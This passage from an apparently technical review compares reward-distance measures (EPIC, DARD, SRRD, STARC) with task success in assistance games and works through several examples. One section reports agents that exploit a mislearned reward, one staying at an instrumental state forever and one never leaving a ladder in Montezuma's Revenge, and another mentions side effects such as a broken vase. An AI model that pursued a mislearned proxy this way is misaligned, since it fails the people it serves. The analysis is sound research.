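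The evaluator can also normalise θ. For simple choices between outcomes, Skalse and colleagues describe fixing one outcome's value at zero and scaling the whole list to unit length, except that complete indifference stays at zero. Each set of preferences then has exactly one representative. But when θ is only part of the reward, normalising can discard information that matters. Suppose making an item takes a minute, which subtracts a known 1.5 from the reward. If θ gives a paperclip a weight of 1 and a staple a weight of 2, only the staple is worth making, but if the weights double to 2 and 4, both are. Doubling θ doesn't double the whole reward, so the two estimates aren't equivalent and the evaluator should keep the scale.

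Some theoretical work deliberately treats rewards that differ only in scale as different. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, note that the field has no agreed way to measure the distance between estimated and true rewards. Their measure compares the values that two rewards assign to the situations a fixed policy reaches, and takes the average gap at the time step where it is largest. They show that planning with the estimated reward loses little value under the true reward if this gap is small for a nearly optimal policy and the estimate never exceeds the true reward. Doubling or shaping a reward changes the measured distance, which suits a setting where both rewards are on a known scale.

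### EPIC: remove the shaping, then correlate

A reward that comes from a neural network has no short list of weights to normalise, so the evaluator needs a distance defined on the reward functions themselves. Gleave and colleagues proposed one called the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which takes two steps.

The evaluator first puts each reward into a standard ("canonical") form:

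C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S and S′ are situations and A is an action, all drawn independently from distributions that the evaluator chooses. The formula takes the reward for a move, adds γ times the average reward for leaving the destination, subtracts the average reward for leaving the starting point, and subtracts γ times the overall average. A high potential at the destination raises the reward for the move and lowers the average reward for leaving the destination, and these effects cancel once the average is multiplied by γ.

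In the hall-and-kitchen example with uniform distributions, the shaped reward averages 3 for leaving the hall, −7 for leaving the kitchen and −2 overall. (Staying put counts as a move here.) For hall to kitchen, the canonical reward is

6 + 0.5 × (−7) − 3 − 0.5 × (−2) = 0.5

The same sum gives 0.5 for kitchen to kitchen and −0.5 for both moves that end in the hall. The true reward has the same canonical form, and the opposite reward's canonical form has all the signs reversed.

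The evaluator then computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a "coverage distribution", a chosen collection of moves, and converts it to a distance:

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Rescaling or shifting either reward does not change their correlation. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for opposites and about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones. In the example, the distance is now 0 for the shaped reward and 1 for the opposite reward. Without the canonical step, the shaped reward's distance would have been 0.49.

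Skalse and colleagues show that this distance is half the Euclidean distance between the two scaled canonical rewards. An evaluator can therefore use it in place of |θ − θ*| in a belief-weighted distance or an energy score, so that a partner no longer loses points for spreading its belief over equivalent rewards.

Gleave and colleagues also prove an upper limit on regret. If R is the true reward and R̂ the estimate, then following the best policy for R̂ loses at most

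16 K ‖R‖₂ (1 − γ)⁻¹ × EPIC distance

where ‖R‖₂ is the overall size of the true reward and K reflects how well the coverage distribution represents the moves that the two best policies make. The limit guarantees that regret vanishes as the distance does, but it is very loose. With uniform coverage of the hall-and-kitchen task, K is 8, and taking the root mean square of the rewards as their size makes the limit about 181 times the distance. The most the robot can lose is 2, so the limit says nothing until the distance falls below about 0.011.

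The distance did better as a practical guide. Gleave and colleagues tested it in PointMaze, where a moving point must get around a wall. Two learned rewards at distances of 0.036 and 0.069 from the true reward trained policies that scored −5.5 and −5.6, close to the −5.2 obtained with the true reward itself. Two others, at distances of 0.57 and 0.78, trained policies that scored −27.3 and −30.7.

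However, the measure can be misleading when the coverage distribution rarely includes the states where two rewards differ. The researchers built a reward called Mirage that matched the true reward except near one spot, where it was higher. Random exploration seldom reached that spot, so the distance was only 0.017, lower than for any of the learned rewards, even though a policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4. Using a mix of random and expert behaviour raised the distance to 0.40.

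### Moves that can happen, and moves that cannot

Because EPIC draws starting points and destinations independently, it needs rewards for impossible moves. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The data used to train a learned reward contains no such moves, so the values it assigns to them are close to arbitrary.

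Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), keeps the two steps but changes the canonical form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

DARD uses a model of the environment to draw S′ from the situations that can follow s, and S″ from those that can follow s′. In a simulated robot arm task, EPIC gave a distance from the true reward of 0.165 for a reward learned from preference comparisons and 0.182 for one fitted directly to reward values. But the policies trained on them scored 32.8 and 82.3 respectively, so EPIC ranked the two rewards in the wrong order. DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.064 and 0.050. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD becomes sensitive to noise when neighbouring moves all earn nearly the same reward, as they do when a robot takes tiny steps.

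They do not prove a limit on regret. Skalse and colleagues also object that the last term of the formula can still use impossible moves, since S″ follows s′ and may not be reachable from S′. They construct a cycle of three situations in which the actions make no difference. Two rewards in this cycle agree on every possible move, so all policies are equally good under both, but the DARD distance between them is still positive.

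*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) addresses the related problem of moves missing from the data. A 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 combinations of start, action and destination, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. The paper's Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) combines DARD's reachable next situations with an average over the whole sample, as in EPIC, and adds four terms to cancel the shaping that this combination would leave behind. The researchers used each distance to identify which agent a reward had come from, across 28 combinations of task and reward type. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 combinations and than DARD in 24. Its advantage was clearest when the researchers had added shaping themselves, the case it was designed for.

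### STARC: bounds in both directions

STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that share three steps: canonicalise, normalise, measure. Its canonical form also removes S′-redistribution, which EPIC and DARD leave in. One version fixes any policy π, such as acting at random, and uses its value function V:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

The average is over the situations S′ that can really follow the action. Shaping a reward by Φ changes V(s) to V(s) − Φ(s), so the potentials cancel. In the hall-and-kitchen example, acting at random has a value of 1 from either room under the true reward. Under the shaped reward, it has a value of 1 from the hall and −9 from the kitchen. Moving from the hall to the kitchen then gives 1 − 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 with the true reward and 6 − 1 + 0.5 × (−9) = 0.5 with the shaped one.

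Next the evaluator divides each canonical reward by its size, leaving an all-zero reward unchanged, and measures the distance between the results. Both the size and the distance can be Euclidean. This STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

Skalse and colleagues prove that for every STARC distance d there is a constant U with the following property. If the estimate ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then switching from π₁ to π₂ loses at most

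U × (best value − worst value) × d

where all values use the true reward. They also prove a lower limit: for some other constant L, there is always a pair of policies for which the loss is at least L × (best value − worst value) × d. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case regret.

Measuring the loss against the range of achievable values improves on EPIC's limit, which uses the size of the reward. In the hall-and-kitchen task, treating the shaped reward as the true one makes EPIC's limit almost nine times larger, although the most the robot can lose is still 2.

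The lower limit is compatible with a remark by Gleave and colleagues that no reward distance can bound regret from below in arbitrary environments, because a STARC distance belongs to one environment. If the next situation is random whatever the agent does, every policy has the same value and regret is always zero. A STARC distance for that environment would treat any two rewards that rank all policies equally as equivalent. EPIC does not depend on the environment's dynamics, so a single EPIC distance can support predictions about environments the partner has not yet met, but its guarantee is weaker.

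| Distance | Changes that leave it at zero | Limit on regret |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Scaling, constants, shaping | Upper, for the two best policies |
| DARD | Scaling, constants, shaping | None proved |
| SRRD | Scaling, constants, shaping | Upper |
| STARC | Scaling, constants, shaping, S′-redistribution | Upper and lower, for any policies |

Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, Skalse and colleagues found a correlation with regret of 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance with the same normalisation. Distances estimated from samples are less trustworthy. In a continuous robot arm task, the estimated STARC distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, although the true distance was 0. The estimate for the reversed reward was 1.71, so the estimates ranked the two rewards correctly, but their values meant little on their own. Nyanhongo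 and colleagues also object that computing a value function is close to the work that direct comparison was supposed to avoid.

### Rewards that depend on two players

These four papers define their distances for a single decision-maker. Wulfe and colleagues' Bouncing Balls task has several moving objects, but the agent controls only one. Skalse and colleagues name the multi-agent setting as a direction for future work.

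In an assistance game, an evaluator can apply the formulas by treating the human and the partner as one agent whose action combines both of theirs. Shaping remains harmless because the potentials cancel regardless of who acts. But the theorems then bound the loss when both players switch to policies chosen with the estimated reward, whereas in the game the human knows θ* and keeps using it.

A small example shows what this leaves out. Two cooks, a human and an AI partner, each choose to chop or stir. The true reward is 1 point if they choose different jobs, plus 1 point if the human chops. The partner's estimate is the same, except that it adds the second point if the human stirs.

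| Human, partner | True reward | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Chop, chop | 1 | 0 |
| Chop, stir | 2 | 1 |
| Stir, chop | 1 | 2 |
| Stir, stir | 0 | 1 |

The two rewards are uncorrelated when treated as rewards for one joint agent in a single repeated situation, and their EPIC distance is 0.71. Whether the partner's mistake lowers the reward the pair earns depends on the order of play. If the partner sees the human's choice first, it takes the other job under either reward, so the mistake has no effect. If both choose at once, the partner expects the human to stir, so it chops. The human, aiming for the best joint outcome, also chops, and they earn 1 instead of the 2 they could have earned.

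The evaluator could instead hold the human's behaviour fixed and treat it as part of the environment, so that the STARC theorems cover the partner's problem. If the human always chops, stirring beats chopping by 1 under both rewards, so the STARC distance is 0. This is correct for the partner's own actions, but it leaves out the partner's use of its reward estimate to predict the human. Because of that prediction, the partner still loses half the reward when both choose at once.

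## What does the error show that task success does not, and what does it miss?

In the cooking example, the partner's estimate was equally wrong in both versions of the game, but the pair lost reward only when the two cooks chose at the same time. An evaluator who records both the value alignment error and the task score (what the pair achieves) can find any of four combinations of high or low error with high or low score.

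| | Good task score | Poor task score |
|---|---|---|
| Low error | The partner understood the human and acted on it | The partner planned badly, coordinated badly or learned too late |
| High error | The partner was lucky, the task was easy or the human did the work | The partner acted on a wrong estimate |

### Good results without understanding

Like the scoring rules, a task score can favour a partner that ignores the human if the evaluator tests only one preference. In the office-supplies game, a partner that always makes 90 paperclips gets the highest possible score when θ* is 0.9. If θ* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, that partner scores 45 on average, whereas one that knew θ* would score about 68.

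Varying the preferences doesn't make the task score reflect inference if the task is too easy. If the partner had a machine that made 90 of each item, every human would get 90 regardless of the partner's estimate. The score reflects inference only when different humans need different actions.

Joint reward can also conceal a weak assistant when the human is capable. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019) addresses this by separating the reward each agent earned. Two agents collect objects, and only the one in the human's role knows which class of object gives +1 (all others give −1). In one experiment the pair averaged 4.7, with 2.8 from the agent in the human's role and 1.9 from the assistant. The total alone would not show whether the assistant had contributed anything.

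Some assistants do well without inferring a reward. They try to increase the human's "empowerment", roughly how much the human's actions can influence what happens next. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues illustrate this with a person facing four doors. One robot tries to infer the person's goal and wrongly concludes that they want door B. Another maximizes empowerment and opens both B and C, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extends the approach to larger tasks, including the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, and reports better results than earlier methods on synthetic benchmarks. Such an assistant has no reward estimate θ̂, so its value alignment error is undefined even when it is useful.

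### Understanding without good results

A partner that knows exactly what the human wants can still fail because it can't work out how to achieve that or because the two players don't coordinate. Suppose the two cooks earn 1 point if they choose different jobs and nothing otherwise, and both know this. The partner's error is 0, but there are two equally good plans. If each cook picks a job at random, they choose the same one half the time and earn nothing.

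Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave this problem to future work. Their result about the best plan assumes that the players agree on it in advance, and they note that a real system would also have to handle uncertainty about the other player's strategy.

The final error also does not show when the partner inferred the reward. A partner that identifies the dish just as the human finishes cooking it has a low final error but has been no help. Recording the error at every step would reveal the delay.

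When the error is high and the score is poor, the wrong estimate may not be the only cause. To check, the evaluator can give the partner θ* and run the task again. If the score stays poor, the partner also has a problem with planning or coordination.

### The same estimate with a different menu

In the office-supplies game, a partner with a larger error can have less regret. As noted earlier, a partner that estimates θ as 0.6 when the truth is 0.9 has no regret with the original options. Suppose a second partner estimates 0.56 when the truth is 0.5. Its estimate is just above 5/9, so it also makes 90 paperclips. These are worth 45 to its human, while the even split would have been worth 50. The second partner therefore has a regret of 5, even though its error is only a fifth of the first partner's.

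If (80, 60) replaces the option (50, 50), the partner can make 80 paperclips and 60 staples. At θ = 0.6 this is worth 72, compared with 54 for 90 paperclips, so the partner that estimates θ = 0.6 switches to the new option. But its human's true θ is 0.9, which makes the new option worth 78 and the 90 paperclips worth 81. The other partner also switches, and this is the best choice for its human.

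| True θ* | Estimate θ̂ | Error | Regret with (50, 50) | Regret with (80, 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 5 | 0 |

Neither estimate changed. An error reduces reward only when the best choice changes somewhere between θ̂ and θ*, and the available options determine where it changes. With the original options, it changes at about 0.44 and 0.56. With (80, 60) available, it changes at about 0.27 and 0.86.

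This is the main reason to measure the error as well as the task score, and a short calculation shows how the error relates to losses on menus that the evaluator hasn't tested. Take a future choice between two options that are equally good at θ = t, and suppose their values differ by c × |θ − t| elsewhere. (For 90 paperclips against the original even split, t is 5/9 and c is 90.) The partner chooses wrongly only if t lies between its estimate and the truth, and it then loses c × |θ* − t|. If t is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, the average loss is

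c × (θ̂ − θ*)² / 2

With c = 90, the average loss per choice is about 4.1 for an error of 0.3 and about 0.16 for an error of 0.06. Over many unfamiliar menus, the partner that had no regret in the original game would lose 25 times as much as the other.

The calculation depends on t being equally likely to fall anywhere. If most real choices depended on whether θ was above or below 5/9, an error of 0.06 that crossed that point would matter more than an error of 0.3 that didn't. The estimate must also still apply in the new task, which it won't if the human cares about different things there.

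### Learning only what the choice depends on

A lower error is useful, but a partner should not necessarily try to make its error as small as possible. Learning takes time and effort, and much of what a partner could learn would never change what it does.

Suppose the partner thinks θ is equally likely to be 0.5, 0.6 or 0.9 and can ask one yes-or-no question before it acts. It could ask either "Is θ 0.9?" or "Is θ 0.5?" In the original office-supplies game, the results, averaged over the three possibilities, would be as follows.

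| Question | Remaining belief-weighted distance | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 60.0 |
| Is θ 0.9? | 0.03 | 60.3 |
| Is θ 0.5? | 0.10 | 61.7 |

Asking about 0.9 removes most of the error but adds little reward. Asking about 0.5 leaves three times as much error but earns as much reward as knowing θ exactly. If the answer is no, the partner still can't tell 0.6 from 0.9, but it doesn't need to, because paperclips are the right choice for both.

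A partner in an assistance game has a reason to ask the more useful question, because its objective is to maximize the human's reward and it learns about that reward only to do so. Shah and colleagues made the general case for this design in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), which Ananthakrishnan and colleagues summarize as showing that such an assistant can satisfy human preferences better than traditional reward learning. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) explains that many methods learn the reward before acting on it, so the decisions the partner will face don't influence what it tries to learn. An assistant that learns and acts at the same time can reduce its uncertainty "where it matters for the decisions it needs to make".

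So a high error isn't always a fault. An evaluator who compared the two questions by remaining error would choose the one that leads to less reward. But if the partner will later face other menus, the discarded information could become useful, and the question about 0.9 might be better. The amount of error to tolerate depends on how many different tasks the partner will have to do.

### When informing the partner costs reward

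Teaching the partner can reduce the human's immediate reward, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show in the office-supplies game with a human whose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to this human and one of each is worth 1, so a human who ignored the partner would make two staples. But a partner that expects this behaviour would conclude that θ is somewhere below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each and the partner understands the signal, the partner makes the even split, worth 50, so the human gives up 0.02 at first and gains 4.1 from the partner's choice.

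In the best pair of policies, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. If both players make only staples, the total is worth 92(1 − θ). One of each followed by the even split is worth 51, and the two totals are equal at the lower limit.

The human teaches the partner only enough for it to choose well. After the human makes two paperclips, the partner can infer only that θ is above 0.55, and its belief-weighted distance averages about 0.15. This uncertainty barely reduces the reward, since 90 paperclips is the best response to nearly every θ in that range.

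Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study the same trade-off over many rounds and propose a measure of the pair's joint success, which they call assistance regret:

assistance regret = α × (reward of the best pair of policies) − (reward the pair earned)

The best pair is chosen in hindsight, once all the human's preferences are known. One rule in the pair assigns the human an action for each preference, and the other assigns the assistant a response to each human action. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that pair's reward the players have to match.

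Ordinary regret compares the assistant's policy with what it would do if it knew θ*. Assistance regret is less demanding of the assistant because it compares the pair with the best possible pair, in which the assistant still sees only the human's actions. If the human has three possible preferences and only two actions, no rule can communicate all three. The pair can then have zero assistance regret, even with α = 1, while the assistant remains unsure which preference the human has. But assistance regret also includes any loss caused by the human's confusing signals, even if the assistant responded to them as well as anyone could.

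The paper gives learning algorithms for both players that achieve low assistance regret for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. Over T rounds, the regret grows at most roughly in proportion to T^(3/4), so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. With some initial coordination between the players, the rate improves to about the square root of T. However, a pair with no regret at this α may still earn only about 63% of what the best pair would. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

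Their analysis also separates the difficulty of finding a good joint plan from the difficulty of coordinating on it. The human's algorithm rarely changes its policy, which gives the assistant time to adapt after each change. Value alignment error doesn't measure the second difficulty.

### A small error with the worst possible result

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) presents a task in which a slight error leads to the lowest possible reward, whereas small errors in the examples so far have had small effects. The error comes from confusing what a person wants for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. In one of the paper's illustrations, an assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. The assistant should cook more vegetables in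 the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

The task has three states:

- The common state gives a reward of 0 per step. An attempt to leave it succeeds with probability ε, which is small.
- The instrumental goal gives −1 per step. The agent can stay there or move on.
- The terminal goal gives a large reward, M, and then sends the agent back to the common state.

The human wants the highest average reward per step, which requires the agent to keep moving. With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, a round trip takes 102 steps on average and earns a reward of 19, or about 0.19 per step.

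Suppose the agent's estimate is correct except that it values the instrumental goal at 0.2 instead of −1. Under this estimate, a round trip earns 20.2 over 102 steps, or 0.198 per step, whereas staying at the instrumental goal earns 0.2 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever, and its true average reward is −1, the worst possible. Yet the estimated and true rewards have a correlation of 0.999 across the three states.

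Marklund and colleagues prove a general version for this task. They consider estimates that, apart from scaling and shifting, have the form

(1 − β) × reward + β × value

where the value of a state includes the rewards that the best policy can expect to collect afterwards. If β stays above some fixed positive number, however small, then the agent ends up with an average reward of −1 whenever M is large enough and ε is small enough. With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, a β of 0.07 is sufficient.

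The earlier result that shaping is harmless does not apply here. Potential-based shaping also rewards the agent for entering a valuable state, but it takes the reward back when the agent leaves. Here the agent collects the extra reward on every step it stays, so it has a reason not to leave.

Standard reward learning can produce this kind of confusion. Marklund and colleagues consider a person choosing between short clips of behaviour, who weighs both the rewards in each clip and the prospects at its end. The learning method assumes that only the rewards in the clip matter. If the clips are single moves from the same state and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the method learns the value function instead of the reward function. In the example above, it would put the instrumental goal 18.6 above the common state, almost as high as the terminal goal at 19.8. An evaluator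 could easily detect an error this large, but smaller errors are harder to detect when the method has mostly separated reward from value.

The theorem covers only the three-state task. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems wherever high-reward states are hard to revisit and the agent can easily return to states with poor rewards but good prospects. They leave a more general theorem to future work and say their definition of confusion is probably too strict for real settings. Their closest practical example is from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent must climb a ladder to get a key. An agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained on a learned reward in 2018 stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

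A low error therefore doesn't guarantee a good result unless we know something about the task. The task score shows this failure as soon as the agent runs, because the average reward is −1. The changed menu is the opposite case, where the agent scores well in the original task but its error suggests problems outside that task.

### Comparing the outcome with what the human expected

Another option is to compare outcomes directly. *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan, 2024) proposes a measure for this called Goal State Divergence. It is the set of facts that are true in the final situation the human expected or in the one the robot produced, but not in both.

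In one example, a human asks a robot to water plants that sit under heat lamps, expecting it to use a watering pail. The robot uses a hose, water hits the lamps, and the greenhouse catches fire. If the human expected "plants watered" and "lamps intact", and the result is "plants watered" and "greenhouse on fire", the divergence consists of "lamps intact" and "greenhouse on fire".

The measure depends on what happens, as a task score does, and compares the robot's side with the human's, as value alignment error does. But it can detect a problem even when the robot has the goal exactly right. Sikes and colleagues assume that the human and robot share a goal specification, and that their disagreement comes from what the human believes about the robot. In the greenhouse example, the human doesn't know that the robot can use a hose.

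To calculate the divergence, the evaluator needs to know both the human's model of the robot and the plan the human expects. Several plans may satisfy the same goal, so even with the model, the evaluator may not know which one the human expects. Sikes and colleagues therefore calculate limits on the size of the divergence. The upper limit is the largest difference between any outcome the human's model allows and any outcome the robot could produce, and the lower limit is the smallest. If the upper limit is zero, the robot can't surprise the human. They then search for the easiest changes to the environment, such as moving the hose out of reach, that bring both limits below chosen thresholds. The upper limit can be much too high because it includes plans that no human would expect.

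The size of the divergence also gives every fact equal weight, so a misplaced watering pail counts as much as a fire. It measures surprise, which isn't always bad. A robot that watered the plants and repaired a broken lamp would have a higher divergence than one that only did what the human expected.

### What neither the error nor the task score records

Value alignment error and the task score usually depend on the same list of features. Shah and Krasheninnikov point out in *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (2019) that systems trained by reinforcement learning are indifferent to anything their reward function leaves out. If a simulated human's reward covers only how clean the house is, a robot that breaks a vase while cleaning can have an error of 0 and a perfect score. Goal State Divergence would count the broken vase only if the evaluator had listed the vase's condition among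 the facts.

The environment can provide evidence about such omissions. In *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah argues that people have already arranged the places they live in to suit themselves, so an unbroken vase in a busy room suggests that someone has been avoiding it. This evidence is particularly useful for identifying what a robot should leave alone, which people also tend to forget to specify. On its own, it strongly favours leaving everything as it is, so the robot needs other evidence about what to change.

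Task success can also miss how much effort the human spent. Two pairs might finish a meal in the same time, with the human doing most of the work in one and very little in the other. Both pairs get the same score unless the reward includes a penalty for the human's actions. A low alignment error may also result from more effort by the human, since a partner that asks fifty questions will usually understand the human better than one that asks five. The evaluator therefore has to count questions and demonstrations separately.

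The two measures also may not show how uncertain the partner is. Suppose one partner in the office-supplies game is certain that θ is 0.5, while another assigns equal probability to 0.1 and 0.9. Both have a mean estimate of 0.5, so an error computed from the mean is the same for both, and both make the even split and earn 50. But if they could give up 5 in reward to learn the human's preference, the unsure partner would do so, expecting to earn 81 afterwards, and the certain one would not. The proper scoring rules described earlier can distinguish these partners if the evaluator has access to their full beliefs.

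## Do the error and the task score agree in experiments?

Few experiments record both how well a partner inferred the human's reward and how much reward it then earned. Two that do are the 2016 study that introduced assistance games under the name CIRL and a 2026 study in which the simulated human tracks what the partner believes. In both, the partner with the lower error usually earns more on average, but error and reward are less closely related than you would expect from the averages.

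### Expert and instructive demonstrations

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' grid experiment, the simulated human steers the robot for the first half of the game, starting from the middle of the map, and then the partner takes over. Each feature measures closeness to one point on the map. Both players know where the points are, and θ gives each point a weight between −1 and 1.

The partner uses maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the human picks a whole path with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. The partner then looks for the reward weights under which paths would, on average, have the same feature totals as the path it saw.

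The experiment compares two ways of demonstrating. An "expert" human takes the path with the most reward, as if nobody were watching. An "instructive" human picks the path that maximizes

reward of the path − η × (distance between the path's feature totals and the target totals)²

The target totals are the ones the partner would expect, on average, from a human with the true θ. The number η sets how much reward the human will give up to inform the partner.

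The paper illustrates the difference on a map with two areas of high reward. The expert goes straight to the better one and stays there, so the partner learns little beyond where the maximum is. The instructive human visits both areas, and the partner's inferred map looks much more like the true one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran both kinds of demonstration with 3 features and with 10, drawing 500 random reward parameters for each condition and testing both demonstrations on the same ones. They recorded three measures:

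- The regret of the partner's policy, which was their main measure.
- The Euclidean distance between the rewards that θ̂ and θ* assign.
- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the paths that a noisily rational human would take under θ̂ and under θ*.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(path) × log(P(path) / Q(path))

The divergence from P to Q is zero when the two are identical, and grows when Q assigns low probability to paths that are likely under P. Swapping P and Q usually changes the result. In the office-supplies game, a human with θ = 0.9 and β = 1 chooses (2,0), (1,1) and (0,2) with probabilities 0.61, 0.27 and 0.12. The divergence from this distribution to the one expected at θ = 0.5 is 0.18, and to the one expected at θ = 0.1 is 0.77.

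Instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures (p < 0.0001 for each). The gap in KL divergence and reward distance was wider with 3 features than with 10, which the researchers interpret as a sign that three weights are easier to teach.

### How measures can agree on average and disagree case by case

The three measures had little to do with each other, however. Their Cronbach's α was 0.47. This statistic, which psychologists often use to check whether the items in a questionnaire measure the same thing, depends on how strongly the items correlate. For k measures on a common scale with an average correlation of r,

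α = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

α is 1 when the measures are perfectly correlated and 0 when they are uncorrelated on average. With three measures, an α of 0.47 corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.23. A small reward distance in one run is therefore weak evidence about the regret in that run.

The measures can disagree partly because they respond to different mistakes. If the partner estimates every reward at twice its true size, its regret is zero but the other two measures aren't. If it overestimates the reward in every cell by the same amount, only the reward distance is nonzero, because all the paths have the same length.

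Regret is also zero for many wrong estimates, which weakens its correlation with any distance. Suppose that θ* in the office-supplies game is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and that one partner overestimates it by 0.05 and another by 0.1. Their average regrets are about 0.23 and 0.90, so over many humans the regret and the error rank the partners the same way. But for 80% of humans, both partners make the best choice and have zero regret, so an evaluator who tested a single human would most likely find a tie.

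The 2016 result is good evidence that better teaching lowers both error and regret on average. It doesn't show that teaching was worthwhile overall, because the regret covers only what the partner does after taking over and leaves out the reward the human gave up by taking an instructive path.

### Expecting too much or too little of the human

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also varied how rational the partner expects the human to be, using a parameter λ that plays the role of β in the partner's human model. If λ is 0, the partner treats the demonstration as random and learns nothing from it. If λ is very large, the partner expects a perfect path, but many values of θ have the same best path, so the human can't signal which one is true. Regret with the instructive demonstrations was lowest at an intermediate λ.

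They plot only regret for this test. The reward distance might have been lowest at a different λ, because a partner that misjudges how rational the human is can get the size of θ wrong and still make the same choices.

### Tracking what the partner believes

Li and colleagues provide the clearest recent comparison, using the ChefWorld and GridWorld tasks described earlier. In ChefWorld, the human and the partner each choose an ingredient at every step, and they earn a reward of 1 if their selection matches the human's dish. In GridWorld, the human likes some points and dislikes others, and the reward anywhere else depends on the squared distances to those points.

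Their method, the Particle Filter-based Hierarchical Dynamic Programming algorithm (PFHDP), drops the assumption that the human can see the partner's belief. The simulated human instead holds 100 guesses about that belief, called particles. After each step, the human updates every guess as the partner would update its belief, gives more weight to the guesses that best explain the partner's last action, and draws a new set of 100 in proportion to those weights. The human can then choose actions that correct what the partner seems to have got wrong.

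Li and colleagues compare PFHDP with three earlier methods, using 200 steps and β = 1 and averaging over 10 runs. They report the following order for the ChefWorld results.

| Method | Treatment of the human | Rank by belief in the true dish |
|---|---|---|
| PFHDP | Noisily rational, estimates the partner's belief | 1 |
| ECIRL-R | Noisily rational, no such estimate | 2 |
| oDec-AIRL | No explicit model, learned through multi-agent training | 3 |
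| ECIRL | Perfectly rational | 4 |

ECIRL came last because its model of the human doesn't allow for the mistakes the simulated human makes. It also earned low rewards. PFHDP earned the most in the two larger versions of ChefWorld, which had 8 dishes with 5 ingredients and 10 dishes with 6.

In GridWorld, Li and colleagues report that smaller errors generally went with higher rewards, and they describe the reward rankings as "broadly consistent" with the error rankings. They present these results in charts, without a table or a correlation coefficient. Readers can compare the order of the methods and see roughly when each one improves, but they can't tell how much the reward rises for a given reduction in error.

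Agreement between two rankings of four methods is also weak evidence. Four methods can be ordered in 24 ways, so two unrelated rankings would match exactly about 4% of the time. If "broadly consistent" allows one swap of neighbouring methods, the chance rises to 17%.

The simulated human also changes with the method, which is another problem. In methods that calculate a joint value for both players' actions, the human acts on that value, while in the others the human acts on their own value and ignores the partner's actions. PFHDP also gives the human a way to track the partner's belief. Its lower error could therefore come from a human who teaches better, a partner that learns better, or both. A human who teaches better may also be a better teammate, so the error and the reward could improve together even if the partner's inference contributed little to the reward.

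### When a more rational human leaves more doubt

Li and colleagues then varied β in ChefWorld, over 500 steps. They measured the partner's belief in the true dish and, separately, the distance between the partner's belief and the human's estimate of that belief. The human's estimate started out random.

| β | Steps until the human's estimate settled close to the partner's belief |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Never |
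| 1 | About 260 |
| 5 | About 140 |
| 10 | About 80 |

With β = 0.5, the human acted so randomly that the partner's belief in the true dish kept rising and falling. The other three settings reached a similar level of agreement about the partner's belief, but the partner's final belief in the true dish differed between them. It was lower at β = 10 than at β = 5.

The main comparison also used β = 1 but stopped at 200 steps, fewer than the 260 above, so its runs may have ended before PFHDP finished converging. They may instead have converged sooner if the human's estimate started closer to the truth.

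Li and colleagues suggest that the drop at β = 10 occurs because highly rational humans are worse at teaching. This is surprising because the human in their model chooses actions by value, which already includes each action's effect on the partner's belief. A larger β should therefore make the human more likely to teach when teaching is worthwhile.

A simpler explanation is that near-perfect behaviour can carry less information. Suppose the human picks one of three ingredients, which are worth 2, 1 and 0 for the true dish and 2, 0 and 1 for another dish. The first ingredient is best for both, so only choices of the other two help distinguish the dishes, and a near-perfect human rarely makes those choices. The evidence in the table is the KL divergence between the distributions of choices expected for the two dishes, which is the average amount one choice adds to the log odds of the true dish.

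| β | Chance of not picking the shared best ingredient | Average evidence per choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 0.060 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.155 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.0005 |

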